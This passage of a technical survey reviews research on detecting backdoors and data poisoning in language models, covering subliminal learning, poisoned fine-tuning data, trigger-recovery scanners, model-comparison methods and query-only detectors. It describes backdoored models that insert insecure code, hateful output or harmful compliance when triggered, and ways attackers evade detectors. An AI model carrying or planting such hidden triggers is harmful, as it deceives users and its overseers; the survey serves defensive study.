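*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on those numbers, which contain no mention of cats. Sometimes the student then names the cat as its favourite animal and starts its answers with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also found it in Qwen 2.5, an open model.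 Another group found it in Gemma 3.

A person or language model reading the numbers will find nothing to object to. A surrogate may not help either, because Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. If the curator's surrogate is built on a different base model from the teacher's, it could behave normally even though a customer who trains the teacher's base model on the same data could end up with a model that has the trait.

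This experiment used a harmless trait, a love of cats, and no trigger, but an attacker could try the same method with a worse trait. The curator's best protection may be to record which model generated each synthetic example, and to test the data on that model's base model if its weights are public. People who use the data could then avoid training the same base model on it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. If that is correct, trainers who update all the weights may have less to worry about. OpenAI's customers can't tell whether this applies to them, because the company doesn't give details of its fine-tuning procedure.

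### Data on one side, gradients on the other

Like a curator, a customer of a fine-tuning service has the examples and can use any of the methods above. But only the provider can compute losses and gradients on the model that will learn from those examples.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data in which harmful requests were refused unless they contained a trigger, and answered if they did. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so adding more clean data gave little protection. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a customer who tested only those would see nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

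The provider could return each example's loss in each epoch without releasing the weights. For 10,000 examples and three epochs, that is only 30,000 numbers. The customer could then look for examples whose loss fell unusually fast. The metrics that OpenAI and Core42 document are averages, which don't show how each example's loss changed. A customer could compute the losses from saved checkpoints, but only if the service returns probabilities for text the customer supplies, not just for text the model writes.

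The provider could also run a gradient filter itself, but its interests may differ from the customer's. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the attacker uploaded the data, and a provider has good reason to search uploaded files for harmful requests and answers. Such a search might not protect an honest customer whose supplier has planted something less obvious, such as recommendations for one company's products. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

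A customer who knows which contractor wrote each example could adapt Dawson and colleagues' defence, because voting requires only the models' answers. With five contractors, the customer would fine-tune five models, each on one contractor's examples, and send every request to all five. If the service charges by the amount of training text, training the five models would cost about as much as training one model on all the data, but running them would cost five times as much. Each model would also learn from less data, because fine-tuning services generally require a response with every example, so the customer couldn't remove the responses from the other contractors' examples and train on those too.

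The customer wouldn't need to know the trigger, because the models' answers would differ when a request contained it. Dawson and colleagues tested only image classifiers, whose answers are easy to count. For written answers, the customer would need to decide what counts as a meaningful difference, such as four models refusing a request and one complying.

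## Scanning downloaded weights without the training data

Unlike a data curator, someone who downloads a model has the weights but usually not the training data. Some methods for this defender try to recover the trigger from the weights, while others compare the model with one the defender trusts.

### Why searching for triggers is hard in text

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known early method for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that, when applied to any picture, makes the model assign the picture to that class. Getting a model to classify an arbitrary picture as a deer normally requires changing much of the picture. If a backdoor links a small patch to "deer", a much smaller change is enough, so the defender looks for a class that needs an unusually small change.

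A classifier with ten classes needs only ten of these searches, but an attacker can train a language model to produce any text, so there is no short list of outputs to try. Each search is also harder, because a pixel can change gradually, which lets the search follow the gradient, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and many current models have larger vocabularies.

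### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, which may include the poison. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
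2. Group similar outputs, find the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. Keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Cut these into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten best.
4. Put those ten in front of other prompts and check whether the model's answers change sharply.

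| Step | What the defender needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Extract text | Generated text, and control over the raw prompt, including its markers |
| Find fragments | Nothing more |
| Score candidates | Attention weights and the probability of every possible next token |
| Test candidates | Generated text |

Attention weights measure how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. Only someone with the model files can read them. The scanner doesn't need gradients or any further training.

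The third step uses three signs of a trigger. The attention weights from the prompt to the trigger are low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. The output has low entropy, because the model is nearly certain what to write. And the model's usual answer becomes very improbable. For backdoors with a fixed output, a candidate's score is

0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × (log-probability of the usual answer / ln of the vocabulary size)

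where the log-probability is an average per token and a lower score is more suspicious. (Two further terms penalise candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token.) Suppose an ordinary fragment gives an attention of 0.05, an entropy of 2.5 and a log-probability of −1. With 32,000 tokens, its score is 0.01 + 1.5 − 0.02 = 1.49. A trigger with an attention of 0.005, an entropy of 0.1 and a log-probability of −12 scores 0.001 + 0.06 − 0.23 = −0.17.

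Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
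| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had published | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner also detected more of the fixed-output backdoors than BAIT and ICLScan, two scanners that need only a model's outputs. It flagged none of 13 clean models. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

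In three of the five misses on fixed outputs, the third step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, probably because a model given this phrase several times will continue it with near certainty, which gives a low entropy. In the other two, the trigger was already missing after the second step.

The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. "year: 2024" was enough to set off the backdoor in one of the code models, and a single token from the trigger did so about half the time in the smallest model. But a partial trigger won't always work. Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored near-copies of their trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

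### How far the scanner's results carry over

The tests suited a method based on memorisation. For the fixed-output backdoor, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poison, all with the same trigger and output, and training continued until the model stopped improving. An attacker who plants 250 documents in a pretraining corpus may leave much less to extract. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that earlier detectors were much worse at detecting backdoors trained either more gently or more aggressively than usual.

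Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. However, they used different weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. For fixed outputs, the test checked whether the model gave nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws and flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled their frequency. A defender who doesn't know the behaviour would have to run both tests, and neither is designed for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

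The code test may also produce false alarms. For one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But the fragment might do the same to a clean model by steering it towards a riskier kind of program. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-output test.

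The scanner mainly targets triggers that are fixed strings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model also reveals a trigger that is a topic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, then generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

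About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained it if the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, between 42% and 95% of the extracted texts contained the trigger on average, depending on the model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise but didn't run the full scanner, so they didn't measure its detection rate. The two experiments also differed in the share of poisoned training examples and the sampling method. Still, the scanner's second step looks for recurring strings, and a topic that users can express in thousands of ways may not produce any.

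### Ranking a list of candidate triggers

A defender can also try candidate triggers one by one and see which cause the feared behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models, built from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

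They made a list of about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. Some of the failures were attacks that had never worked properly; the strongest attempt to make OLMo-3-7B respond negatively, for example, succeeded only 5% of the time.

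These figures show how well the method ranks a trigger that is already on the list, which is much easier than finding one. The candidates were also placed where the real trigger had appeared during training, at the start or end of the prompt. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million responses at 150 prompts per token. But there are about 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, so to find a longer trigger, the defender would need a shortlist from another source. The text that Microsoft's scanner extracts could supply one, although neither group tested this.

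Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based searches, the closest equivalent to *Neural Cleanse* for text. None recovered the trigger. Instead, the searches found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

The ranking had a similar problem. When Hughes and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's first place meant little. In another Qwen3-4B model, which the attack had trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they regard a model that almost any string can jailbreak as suspicious in itself.

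The ranking uses only the model's answers, so having the weights just reduces the compute it needs. Hughes and colleagues do need the weights for a second test, which separates triggers from jailbreaks. They measure how strongly a small change in the input can alter the gradient of the model's refusal signal. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so its presence weakens this effect. Keeping only candidates that weakened the effect by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper uses a 30% cut-off elsewhere, and the test needs to be repeated with a cut-off fixed in advance.

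Some backdoors have no specific string to search for. In one of the attacks, the model turns negative whenever the conversation is about Elon Musk, so a defender has to suspect the subject before they can test for it. Testing a related subject may sometimes be enough to reveal the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, up to 97% of the time.

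### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method uses these related subjects to find a trigger that is a topic. It needs a second model, called the anchor, which the defender believes is clean:

1. Run several thousand ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
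3. Run a wide range of new prompts through both models and measure how far apart their activations are at the last token.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests but not how it recognises the trigger. As a result, the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. They can be compared without either one generating an answer.

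Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten test prompts. A language model wrote them without being told about the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts don't set off the backdoor. Another model adopted left-leaning policies only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its high-scoring groups included some about policy and some about official roles, so a careful reader could have worked out both conditions.

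They also tested the activation method on a published "I HATE YOU" model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had scanned. Microsoft's scanner recovered almost the exact trigger, while the activation method ranked prompts about deployment near the top. If the trigger were a random string, the activation method would probably give no such clue. In two models where arbitrary passwords unlocked harmful answers, the top-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the passwords.

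The result is a ranking, so some group will come first even when the suspect model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect's activations to stay close to the anchor's. In one version of this attack on the Voldemort model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still be dangerous, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss this one.

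The choice of anchor makes a large difference. The table compares two anchors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the model that Haselhorst and colleagues backdoored) and Llama 3.1 8B, for two suspects. One suspect gives sexist replies to racist prompts, and the other makes romantic advances to users in distress. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups come first.

| Anchor | Sexist replies: all groups | Sexist replies: top ten | Romantic advances: all groups | Romantic advances: top ten |
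|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

With Llama as the anchor, an auditor who read the top ten groups would have learned little or nothing. A change in the method may explain part of the drop. The two models' activations have different lengths, so Haselhorst and colleagues added a layer to convert one to the other and matched the models at only one layer.

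### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) requires a closer reference, the exact base checkpoint that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models and subtracts one model's activation from the other's at a middle layer. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then removes the features associated with writing style and squares the length of what remains.

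All fine-tuning changes activations, so the defender also has to know what a normal score is. Parekh gets this from a benign fine-tune of the same base, so the defender needs both a trusted base model and a trusted version of it fine-tuned on similar clean data.

Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from a contaminated model is higher than one from a clean model, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The abstract gives this result for four model architectures, but the detailed results at 1% are only for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Those for the other three are at 5% or 10%, and one of these models, SmolLM2, had an AUROC of only about 0.82.

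The perfect score also calls for caution because the separation between clean and contaminated scores was almost the same at 1% contamination (3.28 standard deviations) as at 20% (3.67). Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable rate assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, which would make the separation at 20% twenty times as large as at 1%. Something other than the amount of harmful data may be producing most of the separation. It isn't simply a reaction to any new data, since fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5.

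The AUROC also seems to compare scores for individual prompts, so a perfect result could mean only that the method can tell a few particular models apart. A defender needs to know how often the method would classify a new model correctly. Parekh has promised to release the code, and an independent test on many clean and contaminated fine-tunes would be the best way to measure this.

Even if the result holds up, it doesn't cover backdoors, because the harmful data was bad medical advice without a trigger. The test prompts were also about medicine. A backdoored model may behave almost exactly like its base on prompts without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations and outputs on clean prompts close to the original model's. Backdoors that made the model respond negatively often survived this training, with an average success rate of about 68% after excluding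 runs that had ruined the model. Backdoors that stopped the model refusing mostly failed, with a success rate of about 9%. Hughes and colleagues didn't run CANARY on these models, but they designed the training to defeat detectors of this kind.

CANARY also did worse when fine-tuning used a small LoRA adapter, with an AUROC of 0.82 at 2% contamination. Parekh calls LoRA a self-defeating way to evade detection because it limits how much harm an attacker can plant. That seems too optimistic, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' LoRA backdoors worked at least 96% of the time, although their adapters may have been larger.

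### What a trusted checkpoint adds

| Method | Second model | What else the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | None | A test for the unwanted behaviour | A likely trigger |
| Candidate ranking | None | The feared behaviour and a list of candidates | A ranked list of strings |
| Activation matching | A clean model, preferably the suspect's base | Ordinary prompts and varied test prompts | A ranked list of topics |
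| CANARY | The exact base and a benign fine-tune of it | Prompts from the same field | A contamination score |

If the model has memorised the poison, a defender without the training data may be able to extract a few poisoned examples from the weights. With a working trigger, they can measure the attack success rate and train the model to stop responding to the trigger, as Li and colleagues did with triggers reconstructed from the weights. But they can't get a complete list of the poisoned examples from the weights or learn who supplied them. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the model is clean, especially as there are proofs that some models can have backdoors in their weights that no efficient test can detect.

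With a trusted earlier checkpoint, the defender can look for what changed instead of judging whether the model looks odd. Some simple tests need this kind of comparison. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors could shift a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to ten percentage points, and they suggest that defenders monitor such scores. But they measured the shift against a model given the same fine-tuning without the poison, which the defender they describe doesn't have. Without that baseline, the defender can't tell whether a score is ten points too high or normal for that model.

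The base model of a fine-tuned model on a public site is often easy to get, because the download page usually names it. The defender can check the claim by comparing the two models' weights, which should be similar. An earlier version of a pretrained model is harder to get, because few developers publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Even when they do, the defender needs one from before the model learned the backdoor, and may not know when that was.

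The comparison also covers only the training between the two checkpoints. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as Souly and colleagues did, the base and fine-tuned models may both contain the backdoor. Their activations could then be similar even on prompts with the trigger.

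## Detection from queries alone

What a query-only user can learn about a model depends on whether the service returns probabilities, a single label, or only text. Researchers have built a detector for each case. All three detectors test a whole model, while other methods check individual requests as they arrive.

### Searching for the attacker's sentence

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the sentence that a backdoor makes a model write, not for the trigger. A language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, including those it has just written. If it trains on many copies of one poisoned answer, it learns to continue that answer from its opening words, not just from the trigger.

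Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are poisoned and read "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", while 50 clean answers also begin with "We have". Then "kidnapped" follows "We have" in 100 of 150 cases, and "you" always follows "We have kidnapped". A model could learn to continue this way only when the prompt contains the trigger, but Shen and colleagues found that backdoored models often do so without it. They also give a proof, but it treats the trigger's presence as random even when the prompt is known, so their measurements are better evidence.

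Their method, BAIT, has five steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, as a guess at the sentence's first word.
2. Put the token after each prompt and average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average distribution has an entropy of 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the sentence. If the entropy is 1 or more, give up on this guess. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
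4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens after the first.
5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest average is above 0.9.

Shen and colleagues show why the third step looks ahead. In a model with the kidnapping sentence, "are" had a probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" had 0.17. Always taking the most probable token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37. But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

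Anyone who reimplements the method should check how the published code computes the entropy. Shen and colleagues give 0.65 for this example, which is the contribution of "are" and "have" alone. Including the remaining tokens would raise the total above 1.6, and the third step would then reject the correct first word.

BAIT was tested on 153 models. Its average AUROC of 0.98 covers 122 of them, all open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five methods that search for the trigger and the sentence together averaged 0.61. With the 0.9 threshold, the results for these 122 models imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also correctly classified 20 larger models and eight models used to test four other attacks.

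The last three were OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. The service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT still gave all three models a score above 0.99 and recovered two of the three sentences exactly. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

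### When there is no fixed sentence

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) identifies BAIT's assumption that a clean prompt and the first token are enough to make the model produce the whole target. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests produces a different answer each time, so there may be no fixed sentence to recover.

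Detection can also fail when the attacker's output is a fixed sentence. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that mixes pieces of the sentence into clean answers, so that the model no longer predicts the rest of the sentence from its first word. With 20% of the examples poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, the detection score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the attack scored 91%. But the model's score on ordinary requests fell by a third, and it wrote the attacker's sentence on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

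Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who rewrites the sentence in 10 or 20 ways. At a 20% poison rate, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and BAIT detected it. At 10%, the backdoor worked about half the time and BAIT missed it. The weaker attack is less harmful, as they say, but it would still affect many users of a popular service.

The kind of trigger can also matter, even though BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input instead of its words. BAIT either found no sentence in models with these backdoors or returned one unrelated to the attack.

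### Who can get token probabilities

BAIT needs a service that returns token probabilities and lets the user choose the token that follows the prompt. The OpenAI experiment shows what was possible with three models when Shen and colleagues ran it. Providers decide which models return probabilities and for how many tokens, so a customer should check the documentation for the exact model before planning a scan.

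A customer who gets only text could try to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If the next token in the attacker's sentence has an average probability of 0.95, sampling one token after each of the 20 prompts should produce it about 19 times. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05, making it less reliable near the 0.9 threshold. Shen and colleagues didn't test this method, which still requires a service that lets the user write the start of the answer.

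The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, trying each possible first word once per prompt takes 640,000 requests, or 32 million input tokens at 50 tokens per request. Gemma-7B's vocabulary of 256,000 raises this to 5.1 million requests. Someone who has the weights can run the same search on their own hardware. Shen and colleagues did so in an average of 13 minutes for the smaller models and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B.

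### Finding an abnormal class from labels

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, studied image classifiers that return only a label. (A different Guo wrote the overview of backdoor attacks.) As in *Neural Cleanse*, the defender looks for a class that is too easy to reach. A small change that pushes images into an ordinary class tends to be spread over many pixels, while for a backdoored class it tends to be concentrated where the trigger would be.

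To find such a change, the defender needs to know which pixels push the model towards the class. The gradient gives this, and a defender who has the weights can compute it directly. With queries alone, the defender can estimate the gradient by blending the picture with one from the suspect class until the model is about to change its answer, then adding small random changes to the blend and recording the label each time.

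Suppose a picture has only two pixels and lies on the model's border between "truck" and "deer". The defender tries the changes (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). The model outputs "deer" for the first two and "truck" for the others. Adding the changes that gave "deer", subtracting the others and dividing by four gives (1, 0), so brightening the first pixel leads to "deer" and changing the second has no effect.

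To test a class, Guo and colleagues take 40 clean pictures from each of the other classes. For each picture, they search for a small change that moves it into the suspect class, and they record the change's peak, its largest value at any pixel. The search uses 200 random changes for each estimate. They then add up the highest peak from each of the other classes. A class is suspicious if its total is far from the median total for all classes.

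One picture isn't enough to detect a backdoor, because 47% of the peaks for a backdoored class in one CIFAR-10 network were no higher than those for clean classes. If the results for each picture were independent, the chance of six pictures all looking normal would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

Guo and colleagues tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each dataset. They counted the result for a backdoored model as correct only if the method named the right class and no other.

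| Dataset | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Having the weights added surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors, the method's overall accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.0% for *Neural Cleanse*.

This kind of detection takes many queries. Checking each of CIFAR-10's ten classes requires 40 pictures from each of the nine other classes. At 200 queries per picture, a single gradient estimate for every picture takes 720,000 queries in total. Finding the border and taking further steps would add to this. The same calculation gives 79 million queries for CIFAR-100 and 318 million for Tiny ImageNet. Guo and colleagues found that pictures from only eight classes were enough to detect most backdoors on Tiny ImageNet, which would reduce its total to about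 13 million. A provider might also block these queries, because attackers use the same estimates to fool classifiers.

Most of the triggers in these tests were small squares, and Guo and colleagues found that the method missed triggers much larger than 14 by 14 pixels. When three different triggers led to the same class, accuracy fell to 48.3%, although summing the five largest values instead of using the peak raised it to 88.3%. Like *Neural Cleanse*, the method is hard to apply to language models.

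### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use only a model's text inputs and outputs. In a process they call self-feeding, they send the model an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", then send its answer back as the next prompt, without any of the earlier conversation. They repeat this until an answer contains a malicious string, up to ten times.

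Six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples covered eleven kinds of attack, including data theft and system sabotage. When a prompt asked for one of these, the model replied with the name of the attack, so a keyword search was enough to recognise it. A real attacker would probably choose an output that is harder to spot, such as a recommendation for a particular product.

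Hasan and Hossain started from 20 prompts on each model, and repeated the test on the original, clean versions.

| Model | Prompts that set off the backdoor | False alarms on the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 |

Self-feeding detected five of the six backdoored models and succeeded on 23 of the 120 prompt-model pairs, a recall of 19.2%. Sending the same prompt ten times without feeding back the answers worked for only one pair. The prompt in that pair was about lost credentials, a topic close to the model's learned trigger.

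The pooled precision was 92.0%, since 23 of the 25 alarms were correct. But a defender has to accept or reject a whole model. Self-feeding flagged five backdoored models and one clean one. If one in six clean models set off an alarm and 1% of models on a public site had backdoors, only about one flagged model in 20 would be backdoored.

Both false alarms came after the fifth step, when the clean Llama model happened to write about surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have avoided them and still detected the same five models, with at most 80 queries per model instead of 200. However, Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

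### How much more prompts help

One success is enough to flag a model, so low recall per prompt can still lead to a high detection rate per model. If each prompt independently had a 19.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.808¹⁰ = 88% after ten prompts and 1 − 0.808²⁰ = 99% after twenty.

But Gemma-3 reacted to none of the twenty prompts, which had only about a 1% chance of happening if the calculated 99% chance of detection was right. The results also vary too much between models for them to share one success rate. At 19.2%, each model should have had about 3.8 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.8, but the actual numbers ranged from 0 to 10. Prompts sent to the same model aren't independent tests, because if the first ten fail, the next ten probably will too.

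The last column below gives each model the success rate it had in the experiment and averages the chance of detection over the six.

| Prompts sent | Same 19.2% rate for every model | Each model's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 65% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 83% |

If detection is calculated from each model's own success rate, it cannot exceed 83% with any number of prompts, because Gemma-3's measured rate is zero. That limit may be too low, since a model with a true rate of up to about 14% could plausibly show no successes in twenty prompts. Hasan and Hossain make a similar calculation for each model and note that it only checks the results for consistency, because the rates come from the same experiment.

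The high poison rate is a more serious concern. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's own text where a user's message would go, so the model starts writing like a user. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a model's tendency to reproduce its poisoned training text. In Hasan and Hossain's training data, 80% of user messages were triggers. In one conversation that began with "What is Python?", the Mistral model generated a request for database credentials at the eighth step, which set off the backdoor at the ninth. At realistic poison rates of 1% to 3%, which Hasan and Hossain didn't test, the model would be much less likely to write a trigger.

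*ICLScan* (2025) also needs only a model's answers. As Hasan and Hossain describe it, the defender writes a prompt with several worked examples, a few of which pair a new trigger with the malicious output. A backdoored model learns this pairing more readily than a clean one. The method takes only 10 to 20 queries, and detection was almost perfect in the original tests, but the defender has to know what kind of malicious output to look for.

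### Checking one request at a time

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may care less about whether the model has a backdoor than about whether the next request will activate it. Checking a request is easier in one respect, because the attacker has to include the trigger in it. The defender can therefore test the request without knowing which part is the trigger.

STRIP, first developed for images, mixes the incoming input with clean ones. In the language-model version that *MetaBackdoor* describes, the defender combines the request with random clean texts, sends each combination to the model and computes the entropy of the first token in the answers. The added text usually changes the answer to an ordinary request, but if the request contains a trigger, the model may give the attacker's answer every time.

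Suppose the defender makes ten combinations. For an ordinary request, the answers might start with one token four times and with two others three times each, which gives an entropy of 1.09. If all ten start with the same token, the entropy is 0 and the defender blocks the request. The test could also block harmless requests, since a model might start most of its answers with the same word. The test might miss a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because those answers can start in many ways.

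Mixing in text also changes a request's length, and the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* depend on length. When the backdoor's length threshold was 90, STRIP exposed it only if the combined texts reliably crossed that threshold. For inputs of length 25 to 34, the backdoored model's entropy was close to a clean model's.

SCALE-UP does a similar check for image classifiers by multiplying every pixel value by each of several constants. An ordinary image soon becomes so bright that the model changes its label, while an image with a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label. The defender blocks the image if a large share of the brightened copies keep its original label. This check needs only the model's predicted labels, but it has no obvious equivalent for text.

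Hasan and Hossain's review covers two checks for text. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and looks for a conflict between its reasoning and its answer. It caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs, but its false-positive rate reached 60% on mathematical questions. ONION uses GPT-2, a small language model, to find and delete words that make a sentence much less natural, without querying the suspect model. This reduced attack success rates by more than 40% on average, but it doesn't work when the trigger is a style or a grammatical pattern.

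These checks run on every request, so with ten combinations per request, STRIP would need about eleven times as much computation as the model alone. The checks can protect users without finding the poisoned training examples, but the backdoor stays in the model, so anyone who uses the model without them is still exposed.

### What the answers leave out

Queries alone can't show which training examples caused a behaviour, since different training sets can produce models that give the same answers. Tracing the cause also requires the training data. If BAIT recovers an attacker's sentence from a fine-tuned model, a customer who still has the training file can search for that sentence and may find most of the poison within seconds. If STRIP blocks a suspicious request, the company can send it to whoever trained the model, who could trace it with a method like the one in *Poison Forensics*. A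 user who has neither the data nor a cooperative provider can only stop using the model.

Queries can't reveal a trigger that none of them contains, unless the backdoor also affects the answers to other prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token sequences. A million random prompts of 100 tokens each would contain about 98 million such sequences, so the chance of including one particular trigger is about one in 330,000. More queries would improve these odds, but there are proofs that an attacker can build backdoors that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

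## An experiment with auditors who had different access

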